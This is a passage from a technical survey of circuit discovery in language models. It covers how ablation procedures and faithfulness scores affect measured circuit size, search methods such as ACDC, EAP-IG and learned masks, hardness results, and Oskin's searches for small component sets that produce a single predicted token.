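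Miller and colleagues mainly tested the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues had got their 87% score by ablating nodes with averages from prompts containing three unrelated names, treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit and model but varied the procedure. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, significantly for nodes but not for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially, and when positions were also treated separately, the median rose well above 100%. This worried them because that version of the test best fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions.

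Two details of the averaging also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average that replaced the ablated parts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template. They had also averaged the logit differences over all prompts before taking the ratio. When Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, the score was substantially higher.

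The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So on many individual prompts the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's preference, even though its errors roughly cancel over the whole set. Because 87% is an average over the set, we can't use it to judge how much computation a particular prediction needs. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

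Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One, which completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, scored much better when ablated edges were given average values than when they were given resampled ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that its discoverers might have trusted the circuit either more or less, depending on the replacement values, if they had tested edges instead of nodes.

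### The empty circuit as a floor

Some predictions stay the same even when the circuit is empty. In the five-token example, the empty circuit still ranks A first, so it would count as sufficient under top-token agreement. It also has lower total variation and KL divergence than the proposed circuit, because it spreads its probability evenly while the proposed circuit favours D and E. Without the last column of the table, a reader might think 0.30 is a fair result.

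Miller and colleagues found this floor in a task that asks Pythia-2.8b which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with their averages, accuracy was still about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations carried the wrong answer. A circuit that scored 33% would therefore be no better than the fully ablated model under the first procedure, but would be better than it under the second.

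Normalised faithfulness subtracts the empty circuit's score, but the ratio becomes erratic when that score is close to the full model's, because the denominator is then nearly zero. It is better to report the empty circuit's score and set aside the predictions that survive without any components, since they can't show that a circuit is sufficient. This control matters most for claims about a single token, where it also helps to repeat the test against a second background.

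Kervadec and colleagues use total variation without such a subtraction. Their control is a random subgraph of the same size that always keeps the residual connections and favours feed-forward edges over attention edges. Their own subgraphs reproduce the model's output better than this control, which shows that their ranking of edges is informative. However, part of the recovery of a very common next word could still come from the floor.

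### Scoring a whole range of sizes

Mueller and colleagues tried to standardise these choices in their benchmark, MIB. They use counterfactual ablation in every evaluation, with a fixed partner for each prompt, and the logit difference as $m$. They calculate normalised faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that a method's score doesn't depend on the size its authors chose. To compare circuits made of different units, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as a corresponding fraction of them.

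They found that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher for methods that find the parts that help with the task, and it keeps rising when $f$ exceeds 1. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is best at 0 and counts overshooting as an error, so it suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the answer. Neither score shows separately whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Both have caught on: *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept them for a competition between methods, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization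 via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses them to evaluate a new one.

Testing every method with the same procedure makes them comparable, but it also favours methods that resemble the procedure. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, one search method reached a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual values to rank the edges, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the test itself uses counterfactual values. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. On that model, counterfactual values scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for learned constants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a single model and a small gap, but it suggests that part of the advantage of counterfactual values in GPT-2 small came from matching the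 test.

The two areas also depend very little on small circuits. The integral runs over the fraction of edges on a linear scale, so sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of its range, and sizes below 1% make up a hundredth. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, in line with the best results on the Mary-and-John task, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.03 across four models. A good CMD therefore doesn't show whether 0.1% or 1% of a model is enough, and a researcher has to look up the faithfulness at that size.

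## Searching for a small sufficient circuit

Once a researcher has fixed the units, the ablation and the score, the smallest sufficient circuit has a definite size, but finding it by trying every possibility is impractical for a large graph. Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subgraphs. An exhaustive search is feasible for 14 heads, as in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, but not for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, where the number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits. Even if the researcher knew that the circuit had 68 edges, there would be about $10^{210}$ ways to choose them.

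### A graph small enough to search completely

A graph with five parts is enough to show where faster searches go wrong. Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" as follows. Part A carries the plural signal from "keys" to "cabinet" in one step. Parts B1 and B2 carry the same signal in two steps, one after the other. Parts C and D turn the signal into a preference for "are", and neither has any effect without the other. The model then predicts "are" whenever this condition holds:

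$$\big(A \ \text{ or } \ (B_1 \text{ and } B_2)\big) \ \text{ and } \ C \ \text{ and } \ D$$

The two routes form an OR, because either one is enough. C and D form an AND, because both are required. Of the 32 possible subgraphs, five are sufficient. Two of those five, {A, C, D} and {B1, B2, C, D}, are *minimal*, which means that removing any part makes them insufficient. The *minimum*, or smallest sufficient circuit, is {A, C, D}.

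If we ablate one part at a time, losing C or D destroys the prediction. Losing A changes nothing because the signal still arrives through B1 and B2, and losing B1 or B2 changes nothing because the signal still arrives through A. A, B1 and B2 therefore all score zero. A researcher who keeps only the parts that score above zero gets C and D, which can't produce "are" because no signal reaches them. Starting with everything ablated and restoring one part at a time does even worse, because no part works alone and all five score zero.

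*Greedy removal* handles the OR better. It permanently deletes a part if the prediction survives without it, then tests the next part on what is left. If it deletes A first, it has to keep the other four parts. If it deletes B1 first, it can also delete B2, which leaves the three-part circuit. In a random order, it returns the larger circuit one time in three, because that is how often it reaches A before B1 and B2. Both circuits pass the same test, and a researcher who ran the search once would not learn that the other exists.

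### What the hardness results cover

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether a method could find the smallest sufficient circuit without trying every candidate. It studies multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of feed-forward layers, and treats single neurons as the parts. For one version of the problem, it proves that deciding whether a given network has a sufficient circuit within a given size limit for a given input is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

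Other versions of the problem are no easier. If a circuit must match the network on every input instead of one, even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every possible counterexample. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also hard. Many of these problems stay hard even for networks with few layers, and for many of them no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer.

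Adolfi and colleagues also identify a weaker goal that is easy to reach. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is sufficient and contains at least one part whose removal would make it insufficient. A binary search can find one. It puts the parts in any order and tests the first half of the list, then tries a shorter list if that half is sufficient and a longer one if it isn't. It stops when it finds a sufficient list that would be insufficient without its last part. For 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests. However, only the last part is guaranteed to be necessary. In the five-part example, with the parts in the order A, B1, B2, C, D, the search returns the whole model.

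These proofs cover the worst case, so they make it very unlikely that any fast method finds the smallest circuit in every network. They don't show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find, since training may never produce the hard networks that the proofs rely on. They are also about perceptrons rather than transformers, although it would be surprising if adding attention made the search easier. Fast searches used in practice come with no general guarantee that the circuit they return is the smallest, so if one returns a circuit with 500 edges, a circuit with 400 might also suffice.

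### Removing edges one at a time

The best-known practical search is greedy removal on the edges of a transformer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call their version ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces the value on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, and runs the model. If $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC deletes edge $e$ permanently when

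$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The search deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the prompts, by less than a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher chooses. Deleted edges stay corrupted for the rest of the search, so later edges are tested with the earlier deletions in place.

ACDC runs the model about once per edge, each time on a whole batch of prompts. On the Mary-and-John task, a search of GPT-2 small took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU when each head had a single input. Some searches that used separate inputs for the query, key and value and kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Search time grows quickly with model size, because a larger model has more edges and each run takes longer.

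In their main result from 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. But the circuit's size depends heavily on $\tau$, which limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. They also tested several values of $\tau$ on a four-layer attention-only model that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. The last column gives the average logit difference between right and wrong names.

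| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau$ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC scored by logit difference, $\tau$ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-built circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, $\tau$ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 34-edge circuit is 2.5% of the graph and closely resembles the hand-built one, but on average both give a wrong name a higher score than the correct one. Anyone who wants a circuit that reproduces the model's ranking of the names needs one of the larger ones.

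ACDC also tends to delete parts that work against the answer. In one search on the Mary-and-John task, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but left out the heads that lower the logit of the right name. With a much lower threshold, it kept those heads, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads nobody had described. When ACDC used the logit difference as its score, it left out the logit-lowering heads at every threshold.

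The order of the tests also matters outside toy graphs. In a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits for a copying task when they tested each layer's heads in increasing order of index, even though the index is an arbitrary label. They also built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR, so either head is enough. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other, which was then necessary, so it found only one of the two.

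### Estimating every edge at once

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Nanda introduced in 2023, avoids testing the edges separately. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss $L$ (a number that is low when the model does the task well) changes when some value inside the model changes slightly. Hanna and colleagues write the score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

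Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The product approximates the change in loss from corrupting the edge, treating the loss as a linear function of the input of $v$. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass (the calculation that yields the gradients), which is a tiny fraction of the computation ACDC requires.

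However, the loss is nonlinear, and a gradient describes only small changes. If the loss is flat around the clean prompt, an edge scores zero even when corrupting it completely would ruin the prediction. For the same reason, EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its loss. On the clean prompt, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows the idea of *integrated gradients* from earlier work on which input words matter. It feeds the model blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, in $m$ steps:

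$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Five steps are enough in practice, which makes the method about five times as expensive as EAP and still cheap.

An OR gate shows the difference between EAP and EAP-IG. Let the output be the smaller of 1 and $x + y$, where each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. At the clean prompt, the sum is 2, so a small change in either input has no effect and EAP scores both as zero. If both inputs change in proportion to the blend, EAP-IG evaluates the gradient at sums of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4 and each input scores −0.4. The scores add up to −0.8, reasonably close to the drop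 of 1 when both inputs are corrupted. EAP-IG therefore keeps both routes, which is useful for describing the model but not for finding the smallest circuit, which needs only one of them.

The highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another, so Hanna and colleagues build a circuit of a chosen size greedily, then drop any node left with no inputs or no outputs. On GPT-2 small, they aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, about 325 to 650, that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than EAP on many of their six tasks. Circuits built from the true effect of ablating each edge were sometimes more faithful than either, but each edge is still ablated separately, so this method has the same problem with parallel routes as in the five-part example.

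For each behaviour in GPT-2 small, Khadka's MechRL uses EAP-IG to select the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. An edge outside this set can't enter the circuit, even if it matters a lot in combination with others. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) then chooses which of the 3,000 to delete. It can delete up to 30 edges at once, and MechRL checks faithfulness after every deletion. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, then applied it to seven new ones. After a short extra round of training on each new behaviour, the circuits had 290 to 700 edges, or 0.9% to 2.2% of the graph, and faithfulness scores between 0.89 and 0.995.

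### Learned masks and forward-pass scores

Instead of deciding on edges one by one, a search can adjust all of them together. It gives each edge a number $g_e$ between 0 and 1, its *mask*, and passes on a mixture of the clean and corrupted values:

$$g_e\, z_u + (1 - g_e)\, z'_u$$

The search then trains the masks by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Its loss is roughly the circuit's error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every edge that stays on. It finally rounds each mask to 0 or 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

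Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which puts masks on nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, puts masks on edges and treats the search as an optimisation problem. DiscoGP, a 2024 method by Yu and colleagues, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, so it can also prune inside the components it keeps.

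Training the masks jointly can detect that two edges matter together, which scoring each edge separately can't. But it takes many forward and backward passes, and it can settle on a circuit that is only better than similar circuits, not the best overall. For example, when either of two routes is enough (an OR), two masks of 0.5 can carry as much signal as one mask of 1, and rounding may then keep both routes or neither. These methods usually add randomness during training to push the masks towards 0 or 1.

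A flexible search can also find a circuit in a model that doesn't have one. Conmy and colleagues shuffled weights inside a trained model so that it could no longer do the task, then searched it for subgraphs whose output matched the original model's. Subnetwork Probing had some success on the shuffled model, most clearly with zero ablation, which suggests that part of its success on real models comes from fitting the masks to the target output. All the methods did much better on the trained model, so their results also depend on what the model learned.

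The approach that uses the least compute needs neither gradients nor a second prompt. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method by Ferrando and Voita, works on any text, running the model once and tracing backwards from the prediction. Each state in the residual stream is a sum of vectors. The method scores each vector by how close it is to the sum, keeps those that score above a threshold, and repeats the step at the nodes they came from. Kervadec and colleagues also rank edges using only the forward pass when they extract a subgraph for an input.

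These scores measure what went into a state, but not how the rest of the model used it. Later layers may ignore what a large vector carries and use a small one to select between "is" and "are". A researcher therefore still has to test the resulting graph by ablation. As Hanna and colleagues note, the method's developers did not set out to measure faithfulness.

### Circuits with a proof of size

None of these searches proves that its circuit is minimal, let alone the smallest possible. A single greedy pass comes closest, but it can keep an edge that later deletions make useless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows what a search would need to do to guarantee more. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a *locally minimal* circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. For the edges of GPT-2 small,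 that is up to a billion tests.

Even when no single part can be removed from a circuit, it may still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one head adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Deleting either head changes the prediction, so both look essential, but deleting both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues give an example in a small logical circuit, where a locally minimal set of three parts can be reduced to one by removing two together. This is a practical concern for language models because their contributions cancel on a large scale.

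The problem disappears if the test of faithfulness is *monotone*, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when parts are added. If greedy removal fails to delete a part, that part will still be needed later, because if a smaller circuit could pass without it, the larger one would have passed without it too. Trying to remove each part once therefore produces a circuit that fails the test if any part or group of parts is removed.

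The usual tests are not monotone, because a circuit that passes can fail after adding a head that lowers the right answer's score. Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity by using a much stricter test. The circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a part to the circuit only limits that part to its actual value, which the test already covered.

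No amount of sampling can confirm such a condition. Hadad and colleagues instead combine a copy of the circuit with the full network to form a single network. They then use a *verifier*, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, to bound the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's.

A monotone test also lets researchers prove that no smaller circuit exists. A set of parts is a *blocking set* if removing it makes the full model fail the test. Every sufficient circuit must then contain at least one part from every blocking set. The smallest collection of parts that does so is the *minimum hitting set*, and Hadad and colleagues prove that the minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets is a minimum circuit. If a search has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of their minimum hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any sufficient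 circuit.

In the five-part example, testing parts one at a time gives two blocking sets, {C} and {D}, so every sufficient circuit has at least two parts. The circuit {C, D} fails the test, so the search moves on to pairs and finds two more blocking sets, {A, B1} and {A, B2}. The smallest circuit with a part from each of the four sets is {A, C, D}. It passes the test, so it is the smallest sufficient circuit. If greedy removal had returned the four-part circuit, we would have known from the lower bound of three that a smaller one might exist.

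Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers often find one. In the experiments, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three parts. Some of the greedy circuits were the same size as the lower bound, which proves that they were minimum circuits for this test.

The networks, though, were small image classifiers for tasks like recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs, and the parts were neurons or image filters. Even for these networks, the proofs were slow. On the digits, a greedy search that checked only sampled inputs took about a third of a second and returned 12.6 neurons on average. A version that proved the circuit agreed with the model over a whole region of inputs took ten minutes and returned an average of 15.8. Only 19% of the circuits found by sampling agreed with the model throughout the region.

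Scaling this up to a language model would take a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion sets of three edges, and each would need a call to the verifier. Current verifiers also can't handle state-of-the-art models. Grouping the edges into 158 nodes would leave about 645,000 sets of three nodes, but the smallest circuit made of such large parts could still include a lot of unnecessary computation.

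### Why published sizes are upper bounds

If a circuit of 500 edges passes a test, the minimum for that test is 500 or fewer. To show that the minimum is at least 400, someone would have to rule out every circuit with fewer than 400 edges, and none of the practical searches for language models does this. Nearly every published size is therefore an upper bound on the minimum for one choice of parts, ablation and allowed error. An exception is the three-head set from the exhaustive search of 14 heads, which is the smallest for its narrow test.

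The bounds can be loose. One of Khadka's new behaviours was a simple syllogism, in which the model has to answer "true" because one statement matches another that is true. The policy first returned a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After the extra training, it returned 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92, so the first circuit had at least four times as many edges as it needed. Khadka adds that a new search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits than the policy does. Searches that repeatedly repair and cut a circuit can tighten the bounds further, but they give no way to tell when to stop.

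A small circuit that passes a strict test shows that the model can make the prediction with little of its computation. If the search returns a large circuit, its size alone doesn't show whether the prediction needs much of the network or the search missed a smaller circuit.

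## Finding the smallest set of components that produces one token

A narrower question is which few components at the last position of the text, where the model makes its prediction, are enough to produce the same token as the full model. Oskin studies this in detail in a single-author preprint from September 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check. In the test, Oskin sets all but a few neurons and attention channels at the last position to zero and lets the earlier positions run normally.

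Most of the measurements come from Oskin's own version of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 components. They cover only fairly confident predictions, in which the top token has a probability of at least 0.3.

### From a logit to a count of components

The first step is to split the predicted token's logit into one contribution per component. Each component adds a fixed vector $c_u$, scaled by an activation $a_u$, to the residual stream. The model divides the final stream by its overall size $\rho$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$, and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding vector $U_t$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so component $u$ contributes

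$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\; \frac{\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)}{\rho} \right\rangle, \qquad \sum_u \kappa_u = N$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\bar U$ is the average unembedding vector. Subtracting $\bar U$ removes the part of the logit that all tokens share, which has no effect on the softmax. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction for "are", it adds 0.6 to that logit. The net total $N$ includes everything except what comes directly from the embeddings.

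A component's effect on a token depends on the sign of its activation as well as its output vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations. Someone who looked only at their output vectors would conclude that these components promote the tokens they suppress.

In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to 20 times the net total, $N$, at the median. The contributions in its favour therefore add up to $21N$, and the absolute values of all contributions add up to $41N$. A set that accounts for 90% has to reach $0.9N$ if measured against the net total, $18.9N$ against the positive total, or $36.9N$ against the absolute total, which is why the three counts (53, 11,974 and 23,971) differ so much.

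The 53 largest contributions add up to about $0.9N$, which is 90% of the net total $N$ but only about 4% of the total push towards the token. Adding the remaining positive contributions raises the sum to about $21N$, and the negative contributions then bring it back down to $N$.

This probably also explains why the threshold makes little difference. In five of the models Oskin trained, raising it from 90% to 99% increased the count by only 16–25%, because the running total is still rising steeply at that point. Other choices affect the count more. Counting each attention head as one component, instead of as 64 channels, reduces the count from 53 to 24. Training the same architecture from different random starting points gave medians between 45 and 107.

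### Thirteen components that the prediction can't lose together

Oskin removed components from the top of the ranking down to find the shortest list whose removal changes the predicted token. The median length was 13. Because the test removes all the components on a list together, it doesn't show that each one is necessary. A shorter list might also work if it skipped some of the top contributors.

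The median also excludes the 27% of predictions that could not be changed by removing any such list of components. In a test that included every prediction, half had changed only after the top 32 components were removed. Removing the same number at random changed at most 5% of predictions, so the ranking does pick out important components. The logit fell by only about half as much as expected from the contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated.

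### Repairing and cutting a set

The components that contribute most to a token's logit are rarely sufficient on their own. Suppose a neuron in the last layer pushes "are" when the subject is plural, and an attention channel in an earlier layer brings the plural signal from "keys". The neuron contributes a lot to the logit, but the channel may contribute almost nothing directly, because its output vector doesn't point towards "are". If we keep the neuron and zero the channel, the neuron no longer receives the plural signal and stops pushing "are".

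Oskin's search is designed to restore such missing inputs. It runs only the components in a set $S$ at the last position and computes the *margin* $m(S)$, the logit of the original token minus the highest logit of any other token. The set is sufficient if the margin is above zero.

The search starts with the shortest list of components whose removal changes the token. If no such list exists, it starts with all the components that make up 90% of $N$. It then zeroes every other component at the position and runs the model, so the remaining components recompute their activations from the input they still receive.

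If the margin is zero or below, the search finds the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its value in the intact model. It then adds the components that normally supply that member, strongest first, until the member's contribution recovers. The prediction also counts as a member, supplied by the components that contribute directly to the logit. The search repeats these steps until the original token ranks first or it reaches its limit on rounds.

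Finally, the method shrinks the set. It tries deleting each member on its own and measures the margin that remains. It then deletes as many of the least-needed members as it can without changing the token, and repeats the process until deleting any one member would change the token. Deleting two members together might still leave the token unchanged, so Oskin describes the sizes as upper bounds.

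In one published example, a passage about football ends "When everything is going well then you just", and the model predicts "have" as the next token with a probability of 33%. The set that produces this token has 18 components, 11 neurons and seven attention channels. A channel in the second layer feeds a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which feeds a neuron in the last layer that promotes "have" above every other token. Removing that early channel from the intact model changes the prediction, while removing any one of the other 17 components does not.

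### What eight components can show

Oskin tried the search on 150 predictions. In 12% of them, the model produced the same token even when every component at the last position was zeroed, because the embeddings were enough. The results exclude those predictions. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, and the sets it found had a median size of eight components, or 0.017% of the model.

Eight random components reproduced the token on none of the 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors reproduced it on 7%. The search failed on about 17 predictions (inferred by subtraction), usually after collecting hundreds of components, 489 on average, so adding more components is not enough to pass the test. But the median of eight covers only the predictions on which the search succeeded, and the others may need larger sets.

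Zeroing the other components at the position also makes the test easier in one respect, because it removes those that raise the scores of other tokens. The remaining components and the embeddings only have to give "are" the highest score, without overcoming all the support that "is" receives in the intact model. Like any top-token test, this one also doesn't measure how far the token's probability falls.

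The search also checks at every step whether the original token has come back. The random sets were not chosen this way, so they don't show whether the search could have found a small set for a different token. A fairer control would be to run the same search for the runner-up. Oskin's results give some reason to think it would often succeed. Oskin compared pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model made different confident predictions. In the six models tested, the losing token at a position still received 63–84% of the winning token's net push, from a similar number of components. If small sets can produce the runner-up too, a set of eight shows how the model could produce "are" but not why it produced "are" rather than "is".

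The output of most sets depends on the text. Oskin kept only the components in each set at a position in another text where the model normally predicts a different token. The sets produced their original token only 7% of the time, and in 89% of cases they produced neither that token nor the right one for the new text.

Even when a small circuit is enough to predict one token, the other components at that position may still be useful. Oskin tested whether they store information for later tokens by keeping only the circuit at one position, with a median of 57 components, and comparing this with keeping a random set of the same size. Keeping the circuit damaged the prediction at that position much less, but the two damaged predictions of later tokens about equally, up to 512 tokens ahead. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly storing information for later. The comparison is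 weak evidence for this, because both versions delete more than 99% of the components at the position and would do similar damage to later predictions even if the deleted components had stored something useful.

### Replacing zeros with a layer's usual output

A position with nearly everything set to zero is unlike anything that occurred in the model's training, so Oskin also tried a more natural background. Much of what a layer does to the residual stream is similar from one text to the next. For each layer $l$, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map $A_l$ that predicts the state leaving the layer from the state entering it. At the median, the map accounts for 74% of a layer's update. That figure is a ratio of lengths. Researchers usually measure explained variance with squared lengths, which gives about 55%.

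To test a set $S$, the experiment replaces each layer's output at the last position with the map's prediction and adds the outputs of the components in $S$:

$$\tilde{x}^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)}A_l + \sum_{u \in S \cap l} a_u c_u$$

Oskin excluded the quarter of predictions on which the maps alone gave the right token. On the rest, the median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the background was zeros. These two medians can be compared with each other but not with the median of eight, because they come from a simpler search and a different sample.

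The agreement suggests that the small sets aren't just an artifact of the strange state that zeros create, but the choice of background still matters. Oskin also compared zeros with average values and with values from other inputs. The choice of replacement hardly affected which predictions changed when the top components were removed, but it changed the sufficiency results severalfold. The preprint therefore describes its claims as claims about necessity, even though its abstract also reports the sets of eight. Anyone who cites the eight should add that the rest of the position was set to zero.

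### Models trained by other people

Oskin then ran the same search on twelve models from other organisations, with up to seven billion parameters. The table also shows the share of each model's components that Oskin reached by tracing back from the prediction through its sources.

| Model | Median sufficient set | Predictions solved | Share reached by tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 6 | 131 of 150 | 2.1% |
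| OPT 125M | 16 | 141 of 150 | 1.5% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 3 | 97 of 150 | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4 | 71 of 150 | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 2 | 134 of 150 | 1.6% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2 | 100 of 150 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 6 | 60 of 150 | 1.1% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2 | 121 of 150 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 65 of 150 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 4 | 102 of 150 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 32 of 60 | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 47 of 60 | 1.9% |

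The abstract gives median set sizes of two to 16 components. A later section gives a range of two to 21 because it also includes the six models that Oskin trained, one of which has an unusual kind of feed-forward layer and a median of 21. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the token in any of the 18 models, while the top contributors did so on up to 22% of predictions.

In Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the search succeeded for fewer than half of the predictions. Almost all the failures were predictions that the embeddings couldn't make alone, so we don't know the median set size for a typical prediction in these models. Oskin notes that the search needs more computation as models grow, and some of the failures may have happened because it ran for a limited number of rounds.

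Very small sets also make it less clear what the test measures. In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was enough for 49 of the 134 solved predictions. A separate search on the same model found 37 such cases, mostly punctuation and function words. Oskin moved these single components to other positions where the model predicts the same token. One that produced a full stop worked in eight of twelve new positions, but neither of two that produced a comma worked anywhere else. The full-stop component seems to be a general way of producing a full stop once almost nothing competes with it, so finding that it is enough reveals little about how the model determined that the sentence was over.

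### Tracing the sources back

A sufficient set can work even though its members have lost most of their usual input. In the intact model, the feed-forward members of Oskin's sets typically get only about a tenth of their input from other members and the rest from components outside the set. To count those outside components, Oskin starts with the components that make up 90% of $N$, finds the earlier components that supply 90% of the net input to each, and repeats this until no new components are found.

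In the main model, this process starts with 53 components and ends with a median of 736, or 1.6% of the model. In the twelve outside models, it ends with between 1.1% and 3.4% of the model, and this share does not tend to grow with model size. The traced graphs range from 700 components in OPT to 11,114 in Mistral 7B. Removing the traced graph changed at least 97% of predictions, while removing the same number of random components changed at most 9%.

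The 1–3% figure leaves out part of the computation behind a prediction. The tracing includes each attention channel it reaches but doesn't continue to the earlier positions that the channel reads from. For "The keys to the cabinet", it would count the channel that brings in the plural signal but not the neurons at "keys" that produced it.

The share also depends on using net totals at every step. About a dozen sources supply 90% of a typical component's net input, but the count rises to many thousands if opposing inputs aren't allowed to cancel. The 90% rule doesn't apply to about a third of the components in the main model's graph, because their net input is zero or negative. The traced graph also isn't reliably sufficient to produce the right token. In one test on GPT-2, keeping only a traced graph of 130 components gave the right token 71% of the time.

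### Finding a circuit for one question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) also look for the parts behind a single prediction, but they keep or remove each part at all positions in the text together. The parts they count are edges between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Most of their tests use MMLU, a collection of exam-style multiple-choice questions. For the corrupted prompt, they keep the answer options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit therefore has to carry what the question contributes to the choice, while the ablated parts still carry information about the options.

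Wu and Barez first used EAP-IG, the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues, to score the edges on one question at a time, but this worked poorly. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, the circuits were no better than random ones until they contained about 100,000 edges. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to scoring edges separately, which misses how the edges work together.

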